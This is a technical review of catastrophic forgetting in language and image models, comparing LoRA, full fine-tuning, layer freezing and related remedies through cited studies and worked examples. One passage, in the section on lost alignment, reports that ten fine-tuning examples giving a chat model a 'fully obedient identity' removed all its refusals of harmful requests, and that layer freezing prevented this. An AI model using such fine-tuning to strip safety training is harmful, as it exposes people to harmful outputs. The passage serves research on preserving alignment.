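When both methods were trained on programming instructions to the same programming score, LoRA had lost little of the model's earlier ability, while full fine-tuning had fallen most of the way to guessing. Full fine-tuning's extra passes over the data could explain some of this, since forgetting grew with training. But after four passes each, full fine-tuning scored lower than LoRA on both programming (0.470) and retained ability (0.512). In continued pretraining on code, LoRA's advantage was small, and it needed five times as much data to achieve it.

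In maths, by contrast, full fine-tuning learned slightly more than LoRA from the instructions for the same retained score, and much more from the web pages. After 16 passes through the maths instructions, the retained scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 for LoRA and 0.559 for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues point out that maths problems written in English are closer to the model's pretraining data than code is. They also note that the mathematical web pages, which are largely English sentences, caused the least forgetting. LoRA may therefore protect old abilities mainly when the new data would otherwise change the model a lot.

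Full fine-tuning can forget less than LoRA if training stops early. On a mixed dataset of conversations, maths, code and science, its retention score after two passes was 0.660, slightly higher than any of the LoRAs (0.649 to 0.653). After six passes it had dropped to 0.621, below all of them.

LoRA reduced forgetting more than the usual ways of restraining training. On programming instructions, Biderman and colleagues also fully fine-tuned models with either weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention calculation during training. Both methods led to about as much forgetting as ordinary full fine-tuning, while the rank-256 LoRA learned as much as they did and forgot less.

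The two main studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that LoRA needs roughly ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and does poorly when applied only to attention matrices. By the rough calculation above, a rank-256 LoRA could hold about 1.4 billion tokens, far fewer than the 20 billion used in continued pretraining, so LoRA should fall behind there, and it did. By the same calculation, a rank-16 LoRA would have room for about 90 million bits, close to the 73 million tokens in the programming instruction dataset. It fell behind on that dataset too, while the rank-256 LoRA kept up.

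### Distance from the base model

To find out why one training method causes less forgetting than another at the same new-task score, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) looked for a single quantity that predicts forgetting. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, matching the two on new-task performance. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between the new task and the old ones. Their tasks were maths, chemistry questions and software tool use for a 3-billion-parameter language model, and picking up a can for a simulated robot.

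Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new tasks only when performance on the old ones fell, most sharply in maths.

What predicted the loss was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model, measured on inputs from the *new* task:

average over new-task inputs x of D( base(·|x) ‖ trained(·|x) )

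This is the direction that gives 0.51 in the earlier yes-or-no example. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks, so a developer can track it during training.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network. They first trained it to recognise pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, then trained it further on the digits alone. The network answered by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so it could be right in many different ways. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). For the language models the figure was 71%, a weaker but still clear fit.

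Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. The size of the change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting in the tiny network, depending on how the researchers measured it. Changes in the activations explained 52% to 55%. Some networks changed their weights a lot and forgot little, and others did the reverse.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the base model because it is *on-policy*, meaning the model trains on its own attempts. Suppose the base model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, gives one correct answer 40% of the time and gives a second correct answer 10% of the time. If training discards the wrong attempts and keeps the proportions of the rest, the new model gives the first correct answer 80% of the time and the second 20%. Its divergence from the base model is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose instead that a supervised dataset contains only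 the second answer. A model that learns to give that answer every time is also always right, but its divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, policy gradient training ends at the always-correct model closest to the starting one. Their proof measures divergence in the opposite direction from their best predictor of forgetting, but in the tiny network the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

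Two experiments support this explanation. The first compared four training methods, which varied in whether they used the model's own attempts and whether they penalised wrong answers. The two that used the model's own attempts, called on-policy methods, forgot little, and penalising wrong answers made no real difference. In the second, the researchers found the correct labels for the digits that were closest to the network's existing predictions, and trained on those with ordinary supervised learning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So the advantage seems to come from which answers the model learns to give, and any algorithm that teaches answers close to the model's existing ones can have it.

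Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. The proof also doesn't cover graded rewards. Training on-policy doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to where it began. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where judges gave ratings and nothing penalised divergence, full fine-tuning on the model's own attempts more than doubled the length of its answers.

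### What this leaves for freezing to explain

If forgetting depends on how far the combined model's behaviour diverges from the base model's on the new task, freezing the base weights reduces forgetting only to the extent that it limits that divergence.

The evidence on LoRA fits this reading but doesn't prove it. Biderman and colleagues counted how many different programs each model wrote in 50 attempts at a problem. Full fine-tuning produced fewer than the base model, and LoRA fell in between. The measure is crude, since two programs that differ by one space count as different, but it suggests that LoRA had moved less from the base model. A decisive test would compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same new-task score and the same divergence from the base model. If LoRA still retained more, freezing would be adding some protection of its own. Otherwise, LoRA would just be a convenient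 way to stay close to the base model.

A low rank also limits training less than it may seem to. Full fine-tuning typically changes weights in many directions at once. In one matrix 4,096 wide, Biderman and colleagues needed more than 1,500 directions to account for 90% of the change. Shenfeld and colleagues also found full-rank changes under every method they tried, including reinforcement learning. Yet a rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, so the number of directions in which training changes the weights is a poor guide to how many it needs. It is also a poor guide to forgetting, because a change in a single direction can be large.

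Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2026), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, make this precise for a simplified transformer with one attention head that repeats in every layer. In this model the token vectors gradually line up with the direction that the value matrix stretches most. Let the *gap* be the difference between the largest stretch factor and the second largest. A LoRA leaves the final direction roughly where it was if

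gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖

Here a is the change LoRA makes to the stretch along the main direction, b is how much it tilts that direction towards the others, and E is the change it makes among the others. Suppose the matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, so the gap is 1. A rank-1 LoRA that adds 0.2 to the second stretch factor satisfies the condition. A LoRA that adds 1.5 is also rank-1 and also leaves the base weights frozen, but it makes the second direction dominant, at 2.5 against 2, so the guarantee fails.

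Koubbi and colleagues also find that a small change can have little effect on the tokens for many layers and then, past a threshold depth, move them somewhere new. Their model is far simpler than a real one, and they use token movement as a stand-in for forgetting. In experiments on real language models, though, this movement coincided with worse predictions on the original kind of text.

Freezing probably offers the least benefit in reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Full fine-tuning already stays close to the base model there, and LoRA learns just as well, so the choice between them depends mostly on memory, storage and the ability to detach the module.

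### Penalising changes in important directions

Since a LoRA can still cause forgetting, some researchers restrain the LoRA itself. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, propose a method called LaLoRA, which makes some changes to A and B more costly than others. Before training, they run a small sample of data from the old tasks through the model and compute the gradient for each number in A and B. The squared gradient, Fᵢ, estimates how sharply the loss on the old tasks would rise if that number moved. Training then minimises

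new-task loss + λ · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where θᵢ is a number in A or B, θᵢ⁰ is its starting value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one number has an importance of 10 and another has an importance of 0.1, moving each by 0.2 adds 0.4 to the sum for the first and only 0.004 for the second. The module can therefore learn the new task by changing the numbers that matter little to the old ones. (Because the gradient for A is zero at the start, this formula puts the whole penalty on B.)

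Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on school maths problems and measured forgetting with the same three tests as Biderman and colleagues. The methods came out close enough on the new task for a fair comparison:

| Method | Old tasks | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, strong penalty | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| LaLoRA, mild penalty | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty on all numbers, strong | 65.7% | 18.4% |
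| Equal penalty on all numbers, mild | 63.3% | 24.8% |

LaLoRA kept about four more percentage points of old-task accuracy than plain LoRA and learned maths almost as well. With a mild penalty, knowing which numbers are important made hardly any difference compared with penalising all numbers equally. New-task scores varied by one or two points between runs, so the two mild versions are hard to tell apart. With a strong penalty, knowing which numbers are important made a large difference, because the equal penalty also held back maths learning. More elaborate versions of LaLoRA, which also track how the numbers interact, did no better than the simple one.

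This success need not contradict *RL's Razor*, which found that the importance-weighted size of the weight change, very nearly the quantity LaLoRA penalises, predicted forgetting only moderately well. That finding compared different kinds of training, and limiting the quantity can still be useful within one kind. Shenfeld and colleagues also mention that penalties of this type can approximately limit KL divergence.

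A developer also has to choose the sample of old data, because the original pretraining data is rarely public. Sliwa and colleagues took theirs from the same three benchmarks they later used to measure forgetting, which favours the method. They also tried sampling from only one benchmark, and for two of the benchmarks the penalty still reduced forgetting on all three. But all three are multiple-choice tests of common sense or school science, so it is unclear how well such a sample would protect quite different skills, such as translation or programming.

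## Merging adapters into the base and training in sequence

The comparisons so far mostly involve one adapter and one new task, but developers often want to add more tasks. If they merge each adapter into the base model before training the next, the base weights can end up quite different from the ones they originally froze.

### How frozen weights come to change

One way this happens is through merging. After training a LoRA on the first task, the developer merges it, attaches a fresh LoRA to the result and trains that one on the second task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, followed this procedure through six tasks in a row. If W₀ is an original weight matrix and ΔW₁, ΔW₂ and so on are the changes from the successive LoRAs, the matrix after n tasks is

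W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔWₙ

The base weights stay fixed during each round of training, but merging the LoRA afterward changes them for the next round. If a weight starts at 3 and the first LoRA adds 0.4, the second round freezes it at 3.4. If the second LoRA adds 0.3, the third round freezes it at 3.7. The total change can also have a higher rank than any single LoRA allows, since six rank-8 changes to the same matrix can add up to a change of rank 48. To recover W₀, the developer needs either a copy of the original weights or a copy of every merged LoRA to subtract.

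Developers can also unfreeze layers later. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) tried this on GPT-2, with each schedule unfreezing more layers than the last. Pandey averaged the activations for each task and measured the cosine similarity between the averages, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.998 when only the output head was trained, 0.994 and 0.991 under two gradual schedules, and 0.854 under full fine-tuning. Gradual unfreezing therefore disturbed the activations far less than full fine-tuning did, though high similarity alone doesn't show that the model learned the new tasks.

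### Intruder dimensions

Merging makes a LoRA's change permanent, so it matters what kind of change LoRA makes. Shuttleworth and colleagues studied this with *singular value decomposition*, which breaks a matrix into separate actions. Each action takes the part of the input along one direction, scales it, and outputs it along another direction. The directions are the *singular vectors* and the scaling factors are the *singular values*. For example, a matrix that turns (x, y) into (3x, y) has two actions, one that scales horizontal inputs by 3 and one that leaves vertical inputs unchanged. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 actions, and those with the largest singular values affect its output the most.

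The researchers decomposed each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They took the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in the fine-tuned matrix and compared each one with *every* singular vector of the original. A fine-tuned vector y is an *intruder dimension* if even its best match among the original vectors xᵢ is poor:

max over i of cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

With the threshold ε at 0.5, a vector whose best match is 0.1 counts as an intruder, and one whose best match is 0.97 counts as an old vector that has turned slightly. The model's total is the number of intruders in all the matrices combined.

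A vector can match none of the old ones, even though together they cover every direction, because it can be a blend of many of them. In 100 dimensions, an equal blend of all 100 old vectors has a similarity of only 0.1 with each of them, and in 4,096 dimensions the similarity is about 0.016. A LoRA that greatly strengthens one existing direction creates no intruder, but it can still cause forgetting, as the simplified transformer in the previous section showed.

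In LLaMA2-7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders with LoRAs of rank up to 256, but not with a rank-2,048 LoRA trained on maths. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten vectors. A likely reason is that LoRA concentrates its change in a few directions. If one of these is new and its stretch factor is larger than any in the original matrix, it ranks first. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none stands out.

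Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula that predicts how strong a LoRA's change has to be before an intruder appears, using the singular values of the original matrix and the largest singular value of the change. They tested it on 18 LoRAs for seven models, multiplying each LoRA's change by a range of factors to find when the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of layers, but assigning every layer the median threshold measured for its LoRA did just as well. The formula was more useful for finding the affected layers. Given one layer with intruders and one without, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. The number of layers with intruders also varied greatly between base models. With rank-256 LoRAs, 91% of layers in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with none in OLMo-2-7B.

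### Do intruders cause the forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base models at different learning rates and found that those with more intruders had forgotten more (rank correlation 0.97). Accuracy on the new task showed no such correlation with the number of intruders. At the highest learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning even after a single task. But a high learning rate might cause both the intruders and the forgetting, so the correlation alone doesn't show that intruders cause forgetting.

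The researchers therefore changed the intruders directly, after training. In each matrix that had any, they took the strongest one, with singular vectors u and v and singular value σ, and rescaled it:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) · σ · u · vᵀ

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, 0.3 shrinks the intruder to 30% of its strength, and 0 removes it. They then measured accuracy on the new task and loss on text like the model's pretraining data. Forgetting here means how much fine-tuning had raised that loss. The table shows some of their results as percentage changes from the fine-tuned model before shrinking.

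| Model and new task | LoRA rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 16 | 0.7 | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, maths | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, programming | 16 | 0.3 | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| RoBERTa-base, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa-base, sentence inference | 1 | 0.3 | −8.3% | −14.5% |

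Mildly shrinking the intruder often removed a large share of the forgetting while barely reducing performance on the new task. Strong shrinking could reduce that performance substantially at low ranks, where the intruder is a large part of what the LoRA learned. In a control on the RoBERTa models, shrinking an original singular vector of similar strength instead made forgetting worse, so the benefit doesn't come from weakening just any strong direction.

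The experiment gives good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting, but they don't seem to cause all of it. In the RoBERTa models, shrinking the strongest intruders to a tenth of their size removed 10% to 52% of the forgetting. Weaker intruders in the same matrices may cause some of the rest. Xie and Alanwar add support from a different kind of test. When they compared changes of equal size, layers past the predicted threshold contributed up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it.

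Their scaling tests also show how abruptly a model can fail. They measured *perplexity*, a version of the loss that rises as predictions get worse, on Wikipedia text. For a rank-256 maths LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, it was 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times. Merging several different LoRAs also adds more change to the same matrices, though it isn't the same as scaling up one LoRA.

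### Six tasks in a row

Shuttleworth and colleagues expected intruders to build up over successive merges, and tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 125 million parameters. They trained it in turn on six tasks: sentence inference, detecting duplicate questions, film-review sentiment, social common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, and fact checking. After each task they merged the LoRA and started a new one. Before testing the model on any task, they retrained that task's output head, so a low score means that the model's activations had become less useful for the task, not just that the old head no longer fitted them.

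LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training continued on later tasks, performance on earlier ones fell much faster in the LoRA models, at every rank, than in the fully fine-tuned model, reversing the advantage LoRA had shown after one task. Each new task added its own intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, while full fine-tuning left the original singular vectors largely in place.

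The lowest ranks had the most intruders and the most forgetting, but the learning rate also varied with rank. The researchers lowered it from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64 to hold what they call the total learning rate constant.

Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of rank in a theoretical study, *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*. They analysed a two-layer network that learns to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then a second. After the first task, they froze the network and its output head, then trained a LoRA and a new head on the second task. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning and reached about the same error on the second task. Raising the rank improved learning only until the LoRA could represent all the features the second task needed, but forgetting kept growing beyond that point. Simple image classifiers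 showed the same general pattern.

A difference in setup could explain why the two studies disagree. Marchetta and colleagues used only two tasks and never merged, so no LoRA was trained on top of another's intruder dimensions. In that setting, extra rank mostly gives the module more ways to interfere with the first task. The six-task result may instead have depended on how strongly each low-rank change pushed the merged weights in a few new directions. Nobody has varied rank and merging separately in one experiment, so this explanation remains a guess.

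### A study in which LoRA forgot almost nothing

Pandey trained BERT-base, another small language model, on four tasks in sequence: sentence inference, paraphrase detection, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and film-review sentiment. Pandey measured forgetting on each of the first three tasks as the drop in accuracy from just after training on that task to after training on later ones. Over five runs, average forgetting was 0.6% with a rank-8 LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. Yet the fully fine-tuned model finished with higher average accuracy across all four tasks, 64.5% against 59.5%.

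Adding the lost accuracy back gives an average accuracy just after training of (4 × 64.5 + 3 × 19.9) / 4, or about 79%, for full fine-tuning and about 60% for LoRA. LoRA forgot little partly because it had learned less in the first place.

LoRA may have learned very little on some tasks. In the paraphrase and grammar tests, more than two thirds of the examples have the same answer, so a model that always gives the more common answer would average about 60% over the four tasks. This would also fit the results of a longer run, in which Pandey added two more tasks. LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6%, but its accuracy on paraphrases fell by about 36 to 37 points. A model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" on that test would lose about 37 points.

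The training settings make weak learning plausible. Pandey gave both methods the same learning rate, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one, and applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, which also tends to hold it back. The comparison with the six-task experiment looks like this:

| | Shuttleworth and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Model | RoBERTa-base | BERT-base |
| Tasks | Six | Four, then six |
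| LoRA rank | 1 to 64 | 8 |
| Matrices with LoRA | All except embeddings | Query and value only |
| Learning rate for a rank-8 LoRA | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |
| Learning rate for full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Between tasks | Merge and start a new LoRA | Not described |
| Output head | Retrained before each test | Not described |

The different results may be due to the amount of training. The six-task sequence began with a dataset of nearly 400,000 examples, while Pandey's began with about 2,500 and included only 2,000 of the film reviews. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that a rank-8 LoRA produced more intruder dimensions as its training set grew. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the two models are about equally large and Pandey got the same pattern from RoBERTa-base, with 1.7% forgetting for LoRA and 24.2% for full fine-tuning.

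Retraining the output head before each test also matters, because it removes any loss that a new head can repair. Without that step, a fully fine-tuned model could score badly on an old task even though its activations still contained most of the information the task required.

The two results are probably compatible. A weakly trained LoRA changes the model little and causes little forgetting, while merging a series of well-trained LoRAs into the same weights can damage old abilities more than full fine-tuning does. Neither study compares methods that learned each task equally well, used the same heads and differed only in whether they merged the LoRAs into the base.

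Pandey also varied how much of BERT was frozen, without LoRA. Training the top two of its twelve layers gave 14.8% forgetting, while training only the output stage gave 3.1%, close to the 2.6% for LoRA in the same set of runs. Pandey concludes that keeping nearly all the weights frozen matters more than the low-rank form of the change. The 3.1% result, with all twelve layers frozen, shows that some forgetting can occur entirely in the output stage. A method that left all the weights trainable but penalised changes to those important for earlier tasks had the highest final average accuracy, 67.0%, despite 15.5% forgetting.

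### Lost knowledge and lost alignment

A model's accuracy on a task can drop even when it retains the knowledge the task requires. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this *spurious forgetting* in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They distinguish a model's knowledge from its *task alignment*, its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

To tell the two apart, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a language model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about people from that group. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

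To try to recover the old ability, the researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model could do well only if it still knew them. It scored nearly 100% when it was retrained after those first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96% when it was retrained at the end of that training. This means most of the drop in accuracy came from lost alignment.

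Something similar happened with a real chat model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, it refused none. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Evidently, something from the safety training had remained in the weights, and ten examples were enough to reactivate it.

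Zheng and colleagues traced the loss of alignment largely to the bottom layers, closest to the input. In their model, the early updates in these layers mostly undid what the model had learned from the first set of questions, and the effects built up through the layers above. So they froze the input embeddings and the bottom layers while training on the new people, and let the upper layers change. This method freezes part of the base model and adds no modules.

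With ordinary sequential fine-tuning, the model ended with 11% accuracy on the old questions. Freezing the bottom seven layers, and stopping once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%, raised this to 44%. Of the other methods that used no stored old data, the best reached 23% after learning the new questions about as well. Mixing stored examples into the new training reached 77% when the researchers kept a fifth of the old data, so freezing the bottom layers is mainly useful when the old data is unavailable.

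How well the method works also depends on the new task. In the safety experiment, freezing the bottom six layers cut the rate of harmful answers after the obedience training from 99.8% to 1.2%. In a sequence of eight instruction tasks for a Llama 3 model, freezing three layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. But when the same model had to learn corrected facts, freezing six layers lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing one layer, and only after the first batch of facts, raised it to 70.9%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that more layers can stay frozen when a new task resembles what the model already does, and fewer when it brings new knowledge in an unfamiliar format.

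A finer-grained approach chooses what to freeze by its role in the old task. In the two-task theory by Marchetta and colleagues, forgetting fell markedly when LoRA could not change the hidden units that most strongly represented the first task, and the network still learned the second task well.

### One adapter per task

The simplest way to stop changes from accumulating is to train every adapter on the original base model and never merge. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend this based on their sequential training results. Training a new adapter then can't damage earlier ones, as with the task-specific adapters of Houlsby and colleagues.

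But if adapters are kept separate, one trained from the original model gets no benefit from what another learned on a related task. Zheng and colleagues also object that adding new layers for each task keeps making the model larger.

Separate adapters also require a way to choose the right one for each request. This is easy if users pick the task from a menu or each customer has their own adapter. It is harder when a single chat window receives every kind of request. Suppose the right adapter gives 90% accuracy, a wrong one gives 50%, and a selector picks correctly 95% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88%. If a single merged model could do all the tasks at 80%, separate adapters would be better only if the selector was right more than 75% of the time. In many systems the selector is also trained, so it can make more mistakes when requests stop resembling its training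 data. Some requests, such as translating a contract and then checking its arithmetic, need two adapters.

Merging all the separately trained adapters into one model removes the need to choose one for each task, but the adapters can then interfere with each other. *VeFA* (2025) reports intruder dimensions in LoRAs for a range of language-understanding tasks and suggests that these dimensions worsen the interference. Switching between separate adapters avoids this problem, as long as the system can identify the task.

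## Performance on data unlike the training data

A model that keeps all its old abilities can still fail at its new task when the inputs differ from the task's training data. For example, a classifier trained on sketches of animals may be given photographs, or one trained on satellite images of North America may have to label images of Africa. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of a pretrained image model with linear probing, which freezes the base model and trains only a new output head. Linear probing usually did worse than full fine-tuning on images like the training images, but better on images unlike them.

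### How full fine-tuning distorts features

The *features* are the activations that the base model passes to the head. Full fine-tuning changes both, but it changes the features only in directions that the training data cover, while any change to the head affects the prediction for every input. The features change unevenly because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input number that the weight multiplies. If that number is always zero in the training data, the weight never changes. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change *distortion*. The head adapts to the features that changed, so it no longer fits the ones that didn't change.

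A model with three weights is enough to show the problem. Its prediction is

v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained weights that compute a single feature, and v is the head. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has gone perfectly, so b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the new head starts at v = 0.5. The only training input is (1, 0), for which the right answer is 1.

If only the head trains, v rises to 1. On the unfamiliar input (0, 1), the model then predicts 1, which is correct.

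Now let everything train. Because x₂ is zero, b₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1. With e = v·b₁ − 1 for the error, and with steps so small that training becomes a smooth flow (*gradient flow*), the other two weights change at the rates

dv/dt = −2e · b₁

db₁/dt = −2e · v

Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same result, so v² and b₁² change by equal amounts, and v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1, and the only positive values that satisfy both conditions are v ≈ 0.83 and b₁ ≈ 1.20. The model is now right on its training input, but on (0, 1) it predicts 0.83 × 1 = 0.83.

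The head v needed to double from 0.5 to 1, but it reached only 0.83 because a change in b₁ made up the rest. That change doesn't improve predictions on inputs that depend on b₂, such as (0, 1). Stopping early wouldn't help, because the prediction on (0, 1) rises with v throughout training and is closest to 1 at the end.

The example depends on good pretrained weights. Suppose b₁ had started at 0.5, with b₂ still at 1. Training the head alone would raise v to 2 to fit (1, 0), and the model would then predict 2 on (0, 1). Full fine-tuning would keep v² − b₁² at zero, so v and b₁ would both end at 1, and the model would be right on both inputs.

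### What the theorem assumes

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks that compute vᵀBx, where the matrix B turns d input numbers into k features and the head v turns those into a prediction. Training minimises squared error by gradient flow, and the head starts at zero or at random values. The theorem also has three assumptions about the data and the features:

- The pretrained matrix B₀ is within a distance ε of an ideal one, with which a single head could give the right answers on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.
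- The training inputs cover only m directions, with m smaller than d − k, and the unfamiliar data include directions outside these. As an illustration, Kumar and colleagues suggest d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100.
- Every combination of the pretrained features depends at least partly on directions missing from the training data.

Then, at every moment of full fine-tuning, the average squared error L on the unfamiliar data satisfies

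√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ measures how strongly the unfamiliar data are present in the direction where they are weakest, θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the missing directions, and w\* is the ideal rule from input to answer. The most useful quantity, φ, measures how poorly the starting head aligns with the ideal head, and is usually large for a random head.

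When the features are perfect, ε is zero and full fine-tuning always has some error on the unfamiliar data, whereas a head trained alone has none. Even then, the theorem guarantees errors in only some of the missing directions, though Kumar and colleagues suspect that a stronger version is true. If the features are poor, ε can make the bracket negative, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

They also prove that full fine-tuning does better on familiar data when the pretrained features are imperfect. In the small model, if b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.5 and the training data include both (1, 0) and (0, 1), no value of v gets both right, but full fine-tuning can correct b₂.

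### Accuracy on ten shifted datasets

Real networks have many layers and aren't linear, so the theory needed testing. Kumar and colleagues trained on six image datasets and tested on ten others that differed from them to varying degrees. They chose the learning rate and the stopping point using only data like the training data. The last column of the table shows results for their remedy, which trains the head first and then the whole model.

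| Trained on → tested on | Full fine-tuning | Head only | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches → photos, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Some kinds of animal → other kinds in the same classes (Living-17) | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Some kinds of object → other kinds in the same classes (Entity-30) | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Satellite images of North America → Africa and Europe (FMoW) | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
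| CIFAR-10 photos → a different photo collection (STL) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photos → a close replica (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Average of all ten shifted tests | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| Average on data like the training data | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Training only the head beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted tests. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and a similar replica of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Both closely imitate the original data, so according to the theory, full fine-tuning should do better on them.

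The average gap is seven points, but the median is only 4.5, because DomainNet and two difficult ImageNet variants have gaps of about 18 to 24 points each. DomainNet is the only dataset where full fine-tuning did worse on images like the training data (84.5% against 89.4%), perhaps because it has only about 20,000 training examples. Overfitting may therefore explain some of its large gap.

Even with early stopping, full fine-tuning was less accurate on shifted data than training the head alone. When Kumar and colleagues chose each method's settings using the shifted test data, which a developer normally couldn't do, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and training the head alone averaged 67.1%. They also tested whether the head-only advantage depends on good pretrained features. With an older pretrained model that was ten points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning was more accurate on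 Living-17's unfamiliar animals, 71% to 66%.

The evidence for distortion itself is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. This 11% difference is in the predicted direction and larger than the measurement error, but it is much smaller than in the linear theory, where features don't move at all in the missing directions. The features of unfamiliar images were bound to move somewhat, because a photograph of a polar bear, for example, shares a great deal with one of a black bear. It's hard to know how much of the accuracy gap the difference in movement explains.

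### Training the head first

If a bad starting head causes the trouble, starting with a good one should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the head on frozen features, then unfreeze everything and continue with full fine-tuning. In the small model, the first stage brings v to 1 and the error to zero, so the second stage changes nothing and the prediction on (0, 1) stays correct. They prove the same result for larger linear networks with perfect features, but couldn't prove a comparable one for imperfect features.

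In practice, training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model gave higher average accuracy than either method alone, on both familiar and shifted data. It takes about as much computing as full fine-tuning, because training a head takes little. On Living-17, it changed the features less than a tenth as much as full fine-tuning did. Developers had used the same two stages before, but not to improve performance on shifted data.

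The remedy freezes the base weights only in the first stage, until the head is ready, and the second stage can change all of them. So at least in these tests, good performance on unfamiliar images required features that still matched the head, and a temporary freeze was enough to achieve this.

### Adapters, soft prompts and averaged weights

The theorem compares full fine-tuning with a trained head, and doesn't cover modules inside the base model, which also change the features. If the small model gets a rank-1 LoRA, its feature weights become 1 + β·a₁ and 1 + β·a₂, where β starts at zero, as usual, and a₁ and a₂ start at random values. Training on (1, 0) changes β and a₁, but a₂ gets no gradient and keeps its random initial value. Once β is nonzero, the second feature weight has shifted by β·a₂, whereas full fine-tuning left it unchanged. Whether LoRA does better on unfamiliar data therefore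 has to be tested by experiment.

Lester and colleagues argued in 2021 that freezing a language model and training only a soft prompt limits the model's ability to memorise cues specific to one dataset. Kumar and colleagues list that paper among several in which training a small part of a model improved results on data unlike the training data. The argument is plausible, but it concerns what the base weights can memorise. If the frozen model already represents a misleading cue, training can still produce a prompt that relies on it.

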